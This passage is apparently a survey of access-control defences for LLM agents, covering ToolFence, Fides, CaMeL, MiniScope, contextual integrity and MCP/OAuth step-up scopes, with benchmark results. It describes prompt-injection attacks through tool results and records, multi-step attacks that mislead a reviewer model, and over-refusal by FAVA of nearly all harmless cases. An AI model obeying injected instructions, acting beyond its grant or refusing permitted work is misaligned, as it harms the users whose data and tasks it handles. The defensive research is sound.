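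A policy written by a model may still vary by chance. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model write policies several times for the same functions, using its most repeatable setting. The functions came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. The policies' overall similarity was only about 0.76, with high agreement in structure (0.91) but much less in meaning (0.60). Deterministic enforcement does not remove this variation, because the code applies whichever version the model wrote.

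Gong and colleagues therefore have the rules written during development. In their system, CSAgent, a model drafts the rules for each application, and developers can review and improve them before anyone uses the agent. During a task, a model only identifies the user's intent, which determines the rules that apply. In tests on three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36 per cent of attacks, added 6.83 per cent to the running time and reduced task performance by 9.33 per cent. If the model misreads the intent, the wrong rules could still apply.

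FAVA divides the work differently. A model reads the task and produces a structured list of the protected data, the proposed actions, the conditions and the destinations, each linked to the passage that supports it. Ordinary code turns this list into a graph of which data can reach which action. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then compares the graph with the policy. The instruction to run tests before committing code, for example, becomes

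commit allowed ⇒ tests passed at an earlier step.

FAVA blocks an action if the constraints conflict, and reports the path that caused the conflict. It also blocks anything the model has marked as sensitive or ambiguous, and never passes these cases to a person.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, using GPT-5.5 for nearly all of the reading, and report that it decided 90.5 per cent correctly. But on two of the benchmarks, OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, FAVA refused 69 of 72 harmless cases as well as stopping 497 of 504 dangerous ones. On OpenAgentSafety, a simple text filter matched FAVA's score of 84.4 per cent by refusing every case, because most of the cases were dangerous. FAVA made no errors on the other 225 cases, in which much of the information was already structured or labelled. The solver seems reliable when it receives accurate facts, but the tests have not yet shown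 that FAVA can recognise a harmless request in ordinary language.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

MiniScope, another system in the survey, calculates the permissions that a proposed plan requires. According to Michael and Roesner, it looks for the smallest sufficient set with an integer linear program, a standard method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In its general form, such a problem gives each permission s a cost c_s and a variable x_s, which is 1 if the system grants the permission and 0 if it does not. The program minimises

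Σ c_s x_s

on the condition that, for every operation in the plan, the system grants at least one permission that covers it.

Suppose the assistant plans to read the sales records, the refunds table and a table of exchange rates, and then send the report. These are the available permissions and their costs, invented for this example:

| Permission | What it covers in the plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
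| Read approved sales records | Sales records | 1 |
| Read refunds table | Refunds | 2 |
| Read exchange rates | Exchange rates | 1 |
| Read whole finance database | Refunds and exchange rates | 6 |
| Send mail | Sending the report | 3 |

The plan needs both the sales records and the mail permission, which together cost 4. It also needs either the two separate tables, which cost 3, or the whole finance database, which costs 6. The lowest total is therefore 7, for four permissions. If every permission cost the same, the program would choose the finance database, because that option takes only three permissions. Someone therefore has to set costs that reflect how much each permission exposes.

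There may also be more than one minimum. Suppose a payments log contains the same refund figures and is also assigned a cost of 2. The log reveals customers' names and the refunds table reveals staff comments, so neither permission is narrower than the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to make such choices and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. If two permissions tie, the software chooses what to expose, even though the user or the finance department may have a clear preference.

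### Choosing a plan before asking for more

Even the exact minimum privileges one plan requires can exceed what the task needs, because another plan may require fewer. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan, so they first search for an adequate plan within the grant.

In the sales report example, the grant covers reading the approved records, sharing the draft with the reviewing agent and sending the result to Alice. Suppose one of the approved records also contains monthly refund totals. The assistant then has at least four plans:

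| Plan | Permissions missing from the grant | Is the result adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Send all finance data to an online analysis service | Read the finance database; disclose it to the service | Yes |
| Read the third-quarter refunds table | Read that table | Yes |
| Subtract the monthly refund totals | None | Yes, unless the user needs refunds by product |
| Report gross sales | None | Only if the user accepts gross figures |

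MiniScope could find the minimum access the first plan needs, but that access would still open the whole finance database. Comparing the plans first leads to the third, which needs no request. If the user needs refunds by product, no adequate plan fits within the grant, so the assistant has good reason to request the refunds table.

This comparison has practical limits. The assistant may have to look around before it knows which plans exist, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first. For example, finance might let it see the names and column headings of tables but not their contents. Some plans also have no clear ranking, such as when one needs sensitive local data and another discloses less sensitive data to an outside company. The system can then present both to the user. Finally, a checkpoint can verify that the proposed plan fits the grant, but when an agent asks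 for more access, the checkpoint cannot easily verify that the agent looked for a narrower plan.

### Settling a choice or widening the grant

A rule that allows using Alice's address but not copying Bob is harder to enforce when both details come from the same untrusted source. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a search for the quarterly report returns the file identifier the agent needs and a request to send a copy to an outside address. Using the identifier fills in a detail the grant left open, but sending the copy would go beyond the grant. If a rule ignored everything from that source, the agent couldn't use the identifier and so couldn't complete the task.

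The paper's defence, SARA, lets tool results supply objects and identifiers but no new operations, recipients or outside effects. It also records where the idea for an action came from. If a planted line tells the assistant to write to Bob, and the assistant finds his address in the company directory, the address comes from a legitimate lookup but the idea of writing to him still comes from the planted line. SARA therefore does not treat the lookup as permission. SARA is not purely rule-based, because a model makes some of its judgements.

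Restricting the format of an answer does not solve the problem either. Zhou and Zhang consider a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" can still cause confidential data to be sent outside the organisation, so the system must confirm that someone gave this source the authority to approve. A user can give such authority in advance, for example by letting an agent follow a manager's task list within set limits.

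### How ToolFence handles a request for more

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) applies this distinction to each value in a call. Before the task begins, a model given only the user's request and reviewed tool definitions writes a list of capabilities, which are records kept by the checking software, not tokens that the agent carries. Each capability specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the permitted origin of each sensitive value and a maximum number of uses. Some values must exactly match the user's request or a trusted record, while others must appear in the output of a particular tool. The agent can freely choose only the values that do not affect authority.

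During the task, ordinary code lets a call run only if

correct stage ∧ correct tool and effect ∧ permitted values ∧ uses remaining > 0.

For example, a user asks for one $100 payment to a company called BillPay. A call that pays someone else fails the third condition, and a repeat of the correct payment fails the fourth. A list of permitted tools would allow both calls.

The initial list may omit something the task really needs, such as the refunds table. ToolFence then proceeds as follows:

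1. The software refuses the call and records it as a pending proposal, with its exact arguments, the task and the current stage. The agent's permissions do not change.
2. A reviewer, which in the experiments is a separate model, approves or rejects the proposal.
3. If the reviewer approves, the software adds a narrow contract for that tool, with those values, at that stage and for a limited number of uses.
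4. The agent has to propose the call again, and the software checks it against the new contract.
5. The software reserves one use before the call runs. It deducts that use if the call succeeds and restores it if the call did not run. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved.

A tool result can supply a value that a contract asks for, but it can never approve a proposal or create a contract. For example, the line "finance has approved access to refunds" in a sales record has no authority. But a reviewer must still judge whether to widen the grant. Li and colleagues report that an attacker can spread instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks necessary, and the reviewer may then approve too much.

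Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence without some of its parts, using Llama 3.3-70B as the agent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark that includes attacks through tool results and the agent's stored memory. With a fixed list of permissions and no way to request more, the agent completed 35.8 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 40.1 per cent with no protection and 44.3 per cent with the full system. Allowing requests raised attack success only slightly, from 4.8 to 5.1 per cent. The increase may be larger against the long attacks that mislead the reviewer, which this test did not include. Without the checks on values, attack success rose to 24.0 per cent.

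Another experiment measured how narrow a grant has to be. The researchers collected 551 proposed calls and labelled 285 of them unauthorised. Grants that specified only a tool let through 89 per cent of the unauthorised calls. Checking where values came from reduced this to 81 per cent, checking the stage of the task reduced it to 41 per cent, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to under 2 per cent. The system accepted every legitimate call at every step. The last two reductions are partly due to the choice of cases, because the researchers deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls.

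All five remaining errors came from one banking task. The user's own request contained the attacker's account number, presented as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from cannot detect this, because the user supplied the number.

To save time, ToolFence stores the general form of an approved contract, without its values, and reuses it in later sessions. This halved the number of reviews in the ASB test. A mistaken approval could also affect later tasks, but each new call must still pass the checks on its values.

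### Results on benchmarks

The table gives ToolFence's results with Qwen3-max as the agent. Each pair of figures compares an unprotected agent with one that uses ToolFence.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
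| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |

The loss of useful work is small, but more than a quarter of the AgentLAB attacks still succeed, and 38.3 per cent do with Llama 3.3-70B. In these attacks, each call can satisfy its contract even though the calls together carry out the attack. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks every value through a special interpreter, took 12.95 times as long. It stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 43.1 per cent of tasks when there was no attack.

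Papers on other systems report similar success on AgentDojo. SARA kept attack success at or below 0.63 per cent there and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to adapt its plan. Ji and colleagues present SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It puts security labels on agents, tools and databases and records the flow of information between them as a graph. Its rules can allow a call, block it or ask the user, depending on the path that led to the call. A rule can therefore cover a request that passed from an untrusted agent to a trusted one, which a check of the last call alone would miss. SEAgent stopped every attack on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

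AgentDojo therefore no longer distinguishes well between these defences. Its attacks follow set patterns, and even AgentLAB's attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who studied ToolFence could probably do better. Li and colleagues also tested agents running on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 3-27B. All the agents they tested are well behind current models, so the results may not apply directly to newer ones. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should also measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users. ToolFence's tests cover the first two but involved no users.

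### Wrong descriptions of tools

A rule can restrict a tool call's effects only if the system can identify them beforehand. AC4A makes this dependence explicit by defining permissions over resources instead of tool calls. It arranges resources in a hierarchy. For example, a calendar might contain days, which might contain events. A function written for each application translates a call into the resources it touches, so the same permission can apply whether the agent uses a programming interface or clicks through a website. The developers demonstrated this with Outlook Calendar and the travel site Expedia. But if the function omits a resource, AC4A will approve access that the user never granted.

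Other systems make the same kind of assumption less visibly. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. FAVA treats all shell commands as one general kind of operation and does not trace what the program does. It would therefore be no better than a reviewer model at detecting that the configuration file for the "make clean" command deletes the source code.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the rules and credentials that implement it, and E(M(P)) all the effects these allow in practice. The function α translates those effects into the terms of the policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The implementation respects the policy if

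α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

that is, if everything it allows is also something the user approved. Software can check this automatically for suitably simple policies, but only if α is accurate and the tools have no effects outside the system's control.

To supply the missing information, Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may read or send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make. A contract that lists too many effects causes needless refusals, and one that lists too few lets unauthorised effects through. Contracts can also go out of date. For example, the supplier of the assistant's charting tool could make it send the figures to an outside service without changing its name or arguments, and every existing rule would still allow the call. ToolFence uses a fixed list of reviewed tool definitions, so a supplier can't gain authority by rewriting a description.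 But if the tool runs on the supplier's server, its behaviour can change while the reviewed definition stays the same.

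## How is access to data decided, as opposed to access to tools?

A rule on a tool call determines whether the call may run. Access to data also raises the question of what the agent may do with the data afterwards, because it keeps a copy of whatever it has read. Suppose the finance department lets the report assistant read the refunds table. The assistant can then paste the figures into the draft, summarise them for the reviewing agent or include them in an email to Alice, all with tools it already has permission to use. Ending the assistant's access later only partly solves the problem because, as Zhou and Zhang note, a stored copy can remain after the right to read the original has ended.

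Since permission to read does not include permission to disclose, a policy for data has to cover where the information goes next.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that applies to decisions about access to data. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), privacy in this theory depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate under the norms of its setting, and is not the same as secrecy, access controls or informed consent. For example, patients expect a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to their employer.

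*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory of contextual integrity in formal logic. The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, called transmission principles. Role-based access control mainly considers who is asking for what. The paper's norms also depend on whom the information is about and on past and future actions, so a norm can require a review before release. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), software can check for violations of norms written this precisely, and researchers have used such a logic to write out several privacy regulations.

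The theory concerns personal information, but the same five questions work for company figures. In the sales report example, the norms might be as follows:

| Sender and recipient | Subject | Information | Condition | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance to the assistant | Customers and staff | Third-quarter refunds table, with staff comments | Only to calculate net sales | Yes |
| Assistant to the reviewing agent | The company | Refund totals by product | Only to check the draft | Yes |
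| Assistant to Alice | The company | Net sales for the quarter | After review | Yes |
| Assistant to Alice | Staff | Comments from the refunds table | Any | No |
| Assistant to Bob | The company | Net sales for the quarter | Any | No |

The last three flows all use the mail tool. A rule on the recipient field would stop the message to Bob, but it could not distinguish a message to Alice containing net sales from one containing staff comments.

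*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) describes two limits of the theory. First, the theory does not cover information that someone can infer from other data. If Alice has the gross figures, she can subtract net sales and learn the refund total, although nobody sent it to her. Second, the theory relies on existing norms, so it cannot identify harm in a practice that people have come to accept. Agents add another problem, which is how software can learn the norms.

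### Predicting the user's choice

One way to decide access to data is to learn from the user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a permission assistant that does this and answers later requests on the user's behalf. They argue that phone apps ask for only a handful of resources, such as location, but an agent may need many pieces of data for a single task, and constantly asking the user would defeat the purpose of automation.

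The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant. The researchers had prepared 65 requests in eight areas of life, including entertainment, travel and finance. Each participant first picked the tools and data the assistant would need for some of the requests, then answered 20 permission questions. The possible answers were always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and always refuse. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant also asked for data it did not need.

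No participant gave the right permissions throughout, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. Participants shared unnecessary items about 78 per cent of the time when they thought the assistant needed them, and about 38 per cent of the time even when they recognised that it did not.

The permission assistant combines two methods. One uses a language model, which receives a description of the user, including age range and attitude to privacy, and the user's earlier decisions, each with the request, the tool and the type of data. The other is collaborative filtering, which online shops use for recommendations. It finds people who answered similarly and suggests what those people would choose. Only high-confidence suggestions go to the language model.

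The combined system matched the participant's choice in 85.1 per cent of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. Participants allowed 5,244 of these requests, so a program that always said yes would have scored 69 per cent. Without any earlier decisions by the user, the system scored 66.9 per cent, slightly worse than always saying yes. With one to four earlier decisions, its score rose to 77.7 per cent.

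The system granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that participants had refused (roughly 350 unwanted disclosures) and refused 14.8 per cent of those they had allowed (roughly 780 needless refusals). If the system answers only when it is confident, accuracy rises to 94.4 per cent, but it decides only 25.9 per cent of requests and leaves the rest to the user.

Errors varied with the kind of data. The system refused access to 87.5 per cent of the payment details that participants were willing to share. In the social domain, it granted access to 23.3 per cent of the data that participants had refused to share. Accuracy was highest for harmless items such as hobbies and fitness goals, where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

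These scores cover only "always" and "never" answers. They exclude requests for which participants wanted to be consulted again, which on average made up more than half of the data requests. The test therefore measures how well the system predicts settled preferences, but not how well it recognises decisions users want to make themselves. The choices were also hypothetical, and a system with a perfect score would repeat users' mistakes as well as their considered decisions.

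### Shaping the answer instead of refusing it

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should often release part of the information, rather than give the yes or no that prediction produces. Its framework, Agent Access Control, has two stages. The first assesses the requester's identity and relationship to the agent, the setting, the apparent purpose, and the legal and social norms that apply. The second adjusts the reply by reducing its detail, masking names and numbers, or rephrasing it in more general terms.

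In one example, a senior manager and a junior analyst each ask for a summary of the same quarterly financial report. The manager, who needs it for a board meeting, receives specific figures and client information. The analyst receives an overview that leaves out sensitive figures and client names and replaces the company's actual strategy with general remarks about "exploring new markets".

Li and colleagues want a separate reasoning engine to make access decisions, because injected text can manipulate the model that does the task. The engine would use a neural network to interpret the situation and formal rules to apply principles such as least privilege. A separate module would be easier to audit than one built into the agent, but it would be slower and might miss some of the context.

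The paper argues a position without testing a system, so nobody knows how much useful work this approach would preserve or how often it would leak. The formal rules could be reliable only if the neural network correctly judged the request and the sensitivity of each passage. A paraphrase is also hard to check, since it may still reveal the strategy or distort it enough to mislead the analyst. Fixed operations carry less risk. For example, Finance could use ordinary code to calculate refund totals by product and give the assistant only those totals, which would keep the staff comments out of its context.

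### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries that label over to everything derived from the data. The system then uses the label, rather than a model's reading of the final text, to decide whether to release something. CaMeL and Fides both apply this method to agents.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model extracts details from untrusted material but cannot give the first one instructions. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

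Fides comes from Microsoft researchers, whose paper is Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its labels record whether data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have tampered with it, and who may read it. If the agent derives a text z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is untrusted if either x or y is. Fides can apply two rules before a tool call:

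- **Trusted action.** Only trusted data may have influenced the decision to make the call and the arguments that matter.
- **Permitted flow.** If the call sends data d to recipients A, every recipient must be a permitted reader, that is, A ⊆ readers(d).

The sales report shows how a label leads to a refusal when the system enforces both rules:

1. The assistant reads the approved sales records. Their label is trusted, with the readers {user, reviewer, Alice}.
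2. With finance's permission, it reads the refunds table. The label is trusted, with the readers {user, reviewer}.
3. It calculates net sales and writes the draft. Because the draft depends on both sources, its readers are {user, reviewer, Alice} ∩ {user, reviewer} = {user, reviewer}.
4. It proposes sending the draft to the reviewing agent. The reviewer is a permitted reader, so the call runs.
5. It proposes emailing the draft to Alice. Alice is not a permitted reader, so the software refuses the call and informs the planning model, which can try something else.

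The refusal doesn't depend on how the email is worded, so rephrasing the figures would not avoid it. But the label can also be too restrictive. The draft may contain only a net total that finance would let Alice see. The software can't determine this, so someone with authority over the refunds has to lift the restriction, which is called declassification.

Under a looser setting, a call that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two rules. The email to Alice would then go out, because the user asked for it and no untrusted text influenced the decision. Using this setting means assuming that the user intended the disclosure. It still prevents an outsider from extracting data, but it does not stop the assistant from including too much in a message the user requested.

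### Hiding text from the planning model

Labels can spread until they block nearly everything. Once a record with a planted line about Bob enters the planning model's context, all the model's later decisions count as untrusted. Once the refunds table is in the context, even a report of gross sales is restricted to the narrower list of readers.

Fides therefore stores such data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the text and stores the result in another variable. The planning model can also request a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The label records how restricted the answer is. A policy may let the agent act on a single untrusted yes or no because it is too short to contain instructions.

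Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planning model in Fides may read a variable when the next step depends on its contents. The model's context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what the model can do afterwards.

Fides controls direct flows of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that influenced those calls. A malicious email can also make the separate model produce an empty or misleading summary.

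### What label checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With its policy checks on, Fides fell for none. The automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

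| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovers part of the lost work in three of the four areas. The exception is travel, where many tasks use tools that may run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks do not reduce how many tasks the ordinary agent completes. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables in Fides. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

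The perfect security result depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

Correct labels do not guarantee a sensible decision either. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden from the agent because they were untrusted. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its size alone and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because only trusted data had influenced the decision.

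### Planning around the labels

When a check fails, the system can ask the user to approve the call instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing agents only by completed tasks is unfair to label systems. An ordinary agent's high scores hold only if nobody checks its actions or a person approves every important one. Their paper therefore measures how many approvals each agent needs and how many tasks it completes without any.

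Prudentia is a system that builds on Fides. Fides does not show the planning model its policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and lose the ability to act. Prudentia shows the model which rule applies to each tool and what label the model's context has. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

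Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require an important action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini. The approvals are totals over all the tasks an agent completed. The figure for Prudentia is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction compared with the ordinary agent.

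| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, the reduction in approvals was larger, from 36.8 with Fides to 19.2 with Prudentia, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 per cent, against 75.7). On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The WASP tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

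The tests had no human participants. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve every flagged call in a successful run, and they measured approvals only in runs without attacks. Endorsement also concentrates the risk in one answer. If the email with the to-do list contains a hidden eleventh instruction and the user endorses the email after a quick look, the label checks will treat that instruction as trusted. Fewer questions may leave users less tired and more careful, but the researchers did not test this.

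### Does a past choice cover a new request?

Prudentia lets users endorse data but not declassify it in advance. Kolluri and colleagues left out advance declassification and prefer approval for each call, because whether private information may be released often depends on the situation. The same reasoning counts against predicted consent, which uses a user's earlier choices to infer what they would allow in new cases.

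In the permission study, about 85 per cent of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart homes. Only 32 to 44 per cent did so in shopping, finance and travel, where mistakes tend to be more costly. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and smart homes but refused in finance, shopping and social matters. The system applied patterns from one group of areas to the other and predicted only 49 per cent of this person's choices correctly.

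*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to compare six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways. User input improved privacy and security, but no design was best in every situation. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the Janus tests showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a permission for one purpose can gradually extend to another, and how an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed.

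Contextual integrity helps explain these failures. A change in any one of the five elements can make a flow inappropriate, and the history that Wu and colleagues use records only some of them. The history includes the type of data, the tool that asks for it and the user's request, but not the person the data is about or where the tool will send it next. A user who has always let the assistant share sales figures with a charting tool has not agreed to send refund data to Alice. Even a correct prediction of what the user would allow would not be enough here, because the refund data belongs to finance and sharing it requires finance's permission.

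Supporters of prediction can reply that the alternative is often a tired user who approves without reading. This is a good reason to automate low-risk requests when the system is confident and the user can correct it, but a prediction is still not an approval. *Always-On Agents* describes a principle that a user's stated intent may reduce an agent's authority but never expand it. A more cautious system would apply the same principle to predictions, so a predicted refusal could hold back data that the grant already covers, but a predicted approval could not open the refunds table. Some of those refusals would be wrong, since in finance the system of Wu and colleagues refused 28.3 per cent of what participants were willing to share.

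## How are temporary permissions issued, passed on and withdrawn?

Once finance agrees to let the report assistant read the refunds table, the system has to issue a credential that the database can check. Ideally the credential gives access only to this table, expires soon, and cannot become broader if the assistant passes part of the work to another agent. Most services issue such credentials through OAuth, the standard many websites use to let users give an app access to their calendar.

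### OAuth scopes and two extensions

OAuth separates the service that holds the data from an authorisation server, which asks the user for consent and issues an access token. The agent's software then sends the token with each request. According to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), the agent therefore never holds the user's password or a long-lived key.

A token carries one or more scopes, short labels that the service defines, such as "files:read". A scope usually covers a kind of operation rather than a particular object, so permission to send one summary to Alice can become permission to send mail in general.

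The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has published two OAuth extensions that help. Rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396, 2023) replace the label with structured details. The assistant's software could ask to send one message to Alice's address, and the authorisation server could show the user those details before issuing the token. Token exchange (RFC 8693, 2020) lets software trade one token for another. The assistant could present its own token and receive a second one for the reviewing agent. This second token would identify both the user and the agent acting for the user. The authorisation server sets what the new token allows, so the exchange may or may not narrow the permission.

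The current rules for agents' tools are in the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026. Its list of standards includes neither extension, although an authorisation server may still support them. MCP also requires OAuth 2.1, which is itself still an IETF draft. Lombardo and co-authors have drafted a general format that any OAuth service could use to tell a client what authorisation it lacks. This is an individual proposal, and its second revision was due to expire on 1 January 2026.

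| Component | Purpose | IETF status | Listed by MCP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Core rules for issuing and using tokens | Draft | Yes, required |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Tie a token to one server | Published | Yes, required |
| Client ID metadata documents | Identify the client software | Draft | Yes, recommended |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Trade one token for another | Published | No |
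| Rich authorisation requests (RFC 9396) | Describe a permission in detail | Published | No |
| Step-up authorisation challenge | Describe missing authorisation | Individual draft | No |

### Asking for another scope during a task

Suppose the assistant holds a token for the approved sales records and tries to read the refunds table through finance's MCP server. The specification calls the procedure that follows "step-up authorization":

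1. The server rejects the call with the error "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes that the operation needs.
2. The assistant's software adds these to the scopes it requested earlier and sends the whole set to the authorisation server.
3. The authorisation server asks the user for consent if necessary, then issues a new token.
4. The software retries the original call. If this keeps failing, it should give up after a few attempts.

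Each token is valid for only one MCP server, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the finance server passed the assistant's token to the mail server, the mail server would have to refuse it. The July revision also clarified that client software must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The second step adds scopes without removing any, so the token becomes more powerful as the task goes on, even if the assistant has finished with the earlier data. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need further privileges along the way, so the client should keep the scopes it has already requested. This prevents the assistant from losing access to the sales records when it gains access to refunds. If a server fails to list the scopes it needs, the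 client requests every scope the server advertises, which can make the token more powerful still.

Scopes also stay valid after the user has stopped paying attention. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database, using an administrator scope the user granted three hours earlier. The call goes through because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. Step-up authorisation gives the server no way to require fresh confirmation from a person. Consent in client apps can also be broad. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that a user who lets an agent read one public issue through the GitHub tool may also give it access to every repository the tool exposes.

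An MCP server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments, so a careful developer could require a special scope for deletions. But MCP does not require this, and authorisation itself is optional. MCP also has no built-in policy check before each call, according to a Microsoft post introducing the company's own product for that purpose.

Product support has also lagged behind the specification. The software company WunderGraph tested MCP's official example client and concluded in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* that step-up was not yet a solved problem. In February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the app offered no way to grant a further scope within a session, so the user had to log out and give consent again from the start. This is one report about one version, and it predates the July revision.

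### AgentCap's token for a single call

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) replace the broad session token with a capability token for each tool call. Their system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its MCP servers. The table shows the limits their policy for a banking assistant sets on a token for sending money.

| Part of the token | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agent and session | Only the agent and session that requested it |
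| Action and resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| Intent | Pay a bill or send a payment |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds |
| Budget | One call |

To obtain the token, the agent proposes a call and declares its intent. The policy engine, which is ordinary code, issues a token only if the call passes seven checks. The agent must not be isolated for earlier misconduct, and its trust score must be high enough. The tool must be in the catalogue, and the policy must permit the declared intent. The agent must already hold valid tokens for any prerequisite calls, in this case reading the balance, and must not hold a token that would form a forbidden combination with the new one. Trusted material, such as the user's request, must support protected arguments such as the payee.

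The engine signs the token cryptographically so that any change to its limits can be detected. The agent presents the token to a gateway in front of the tool. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining budget, the agent's identity, and whether the call matches the token's action and resource. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the token, because a revoked token still has a valid signature.

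The declared intent offers limited protection because the model supplies it, and a misled agent can declare "pay a bill" while paying an attacker. Suresh and Gao do not treat it as evidence of good behaviour. The declared intent prevents the agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose under a different one, while the check on the payee's origin stops the fraudulent payment.

They tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models. Each pair of figures compares the unprotected agent with the same agent under AgentCap.

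| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

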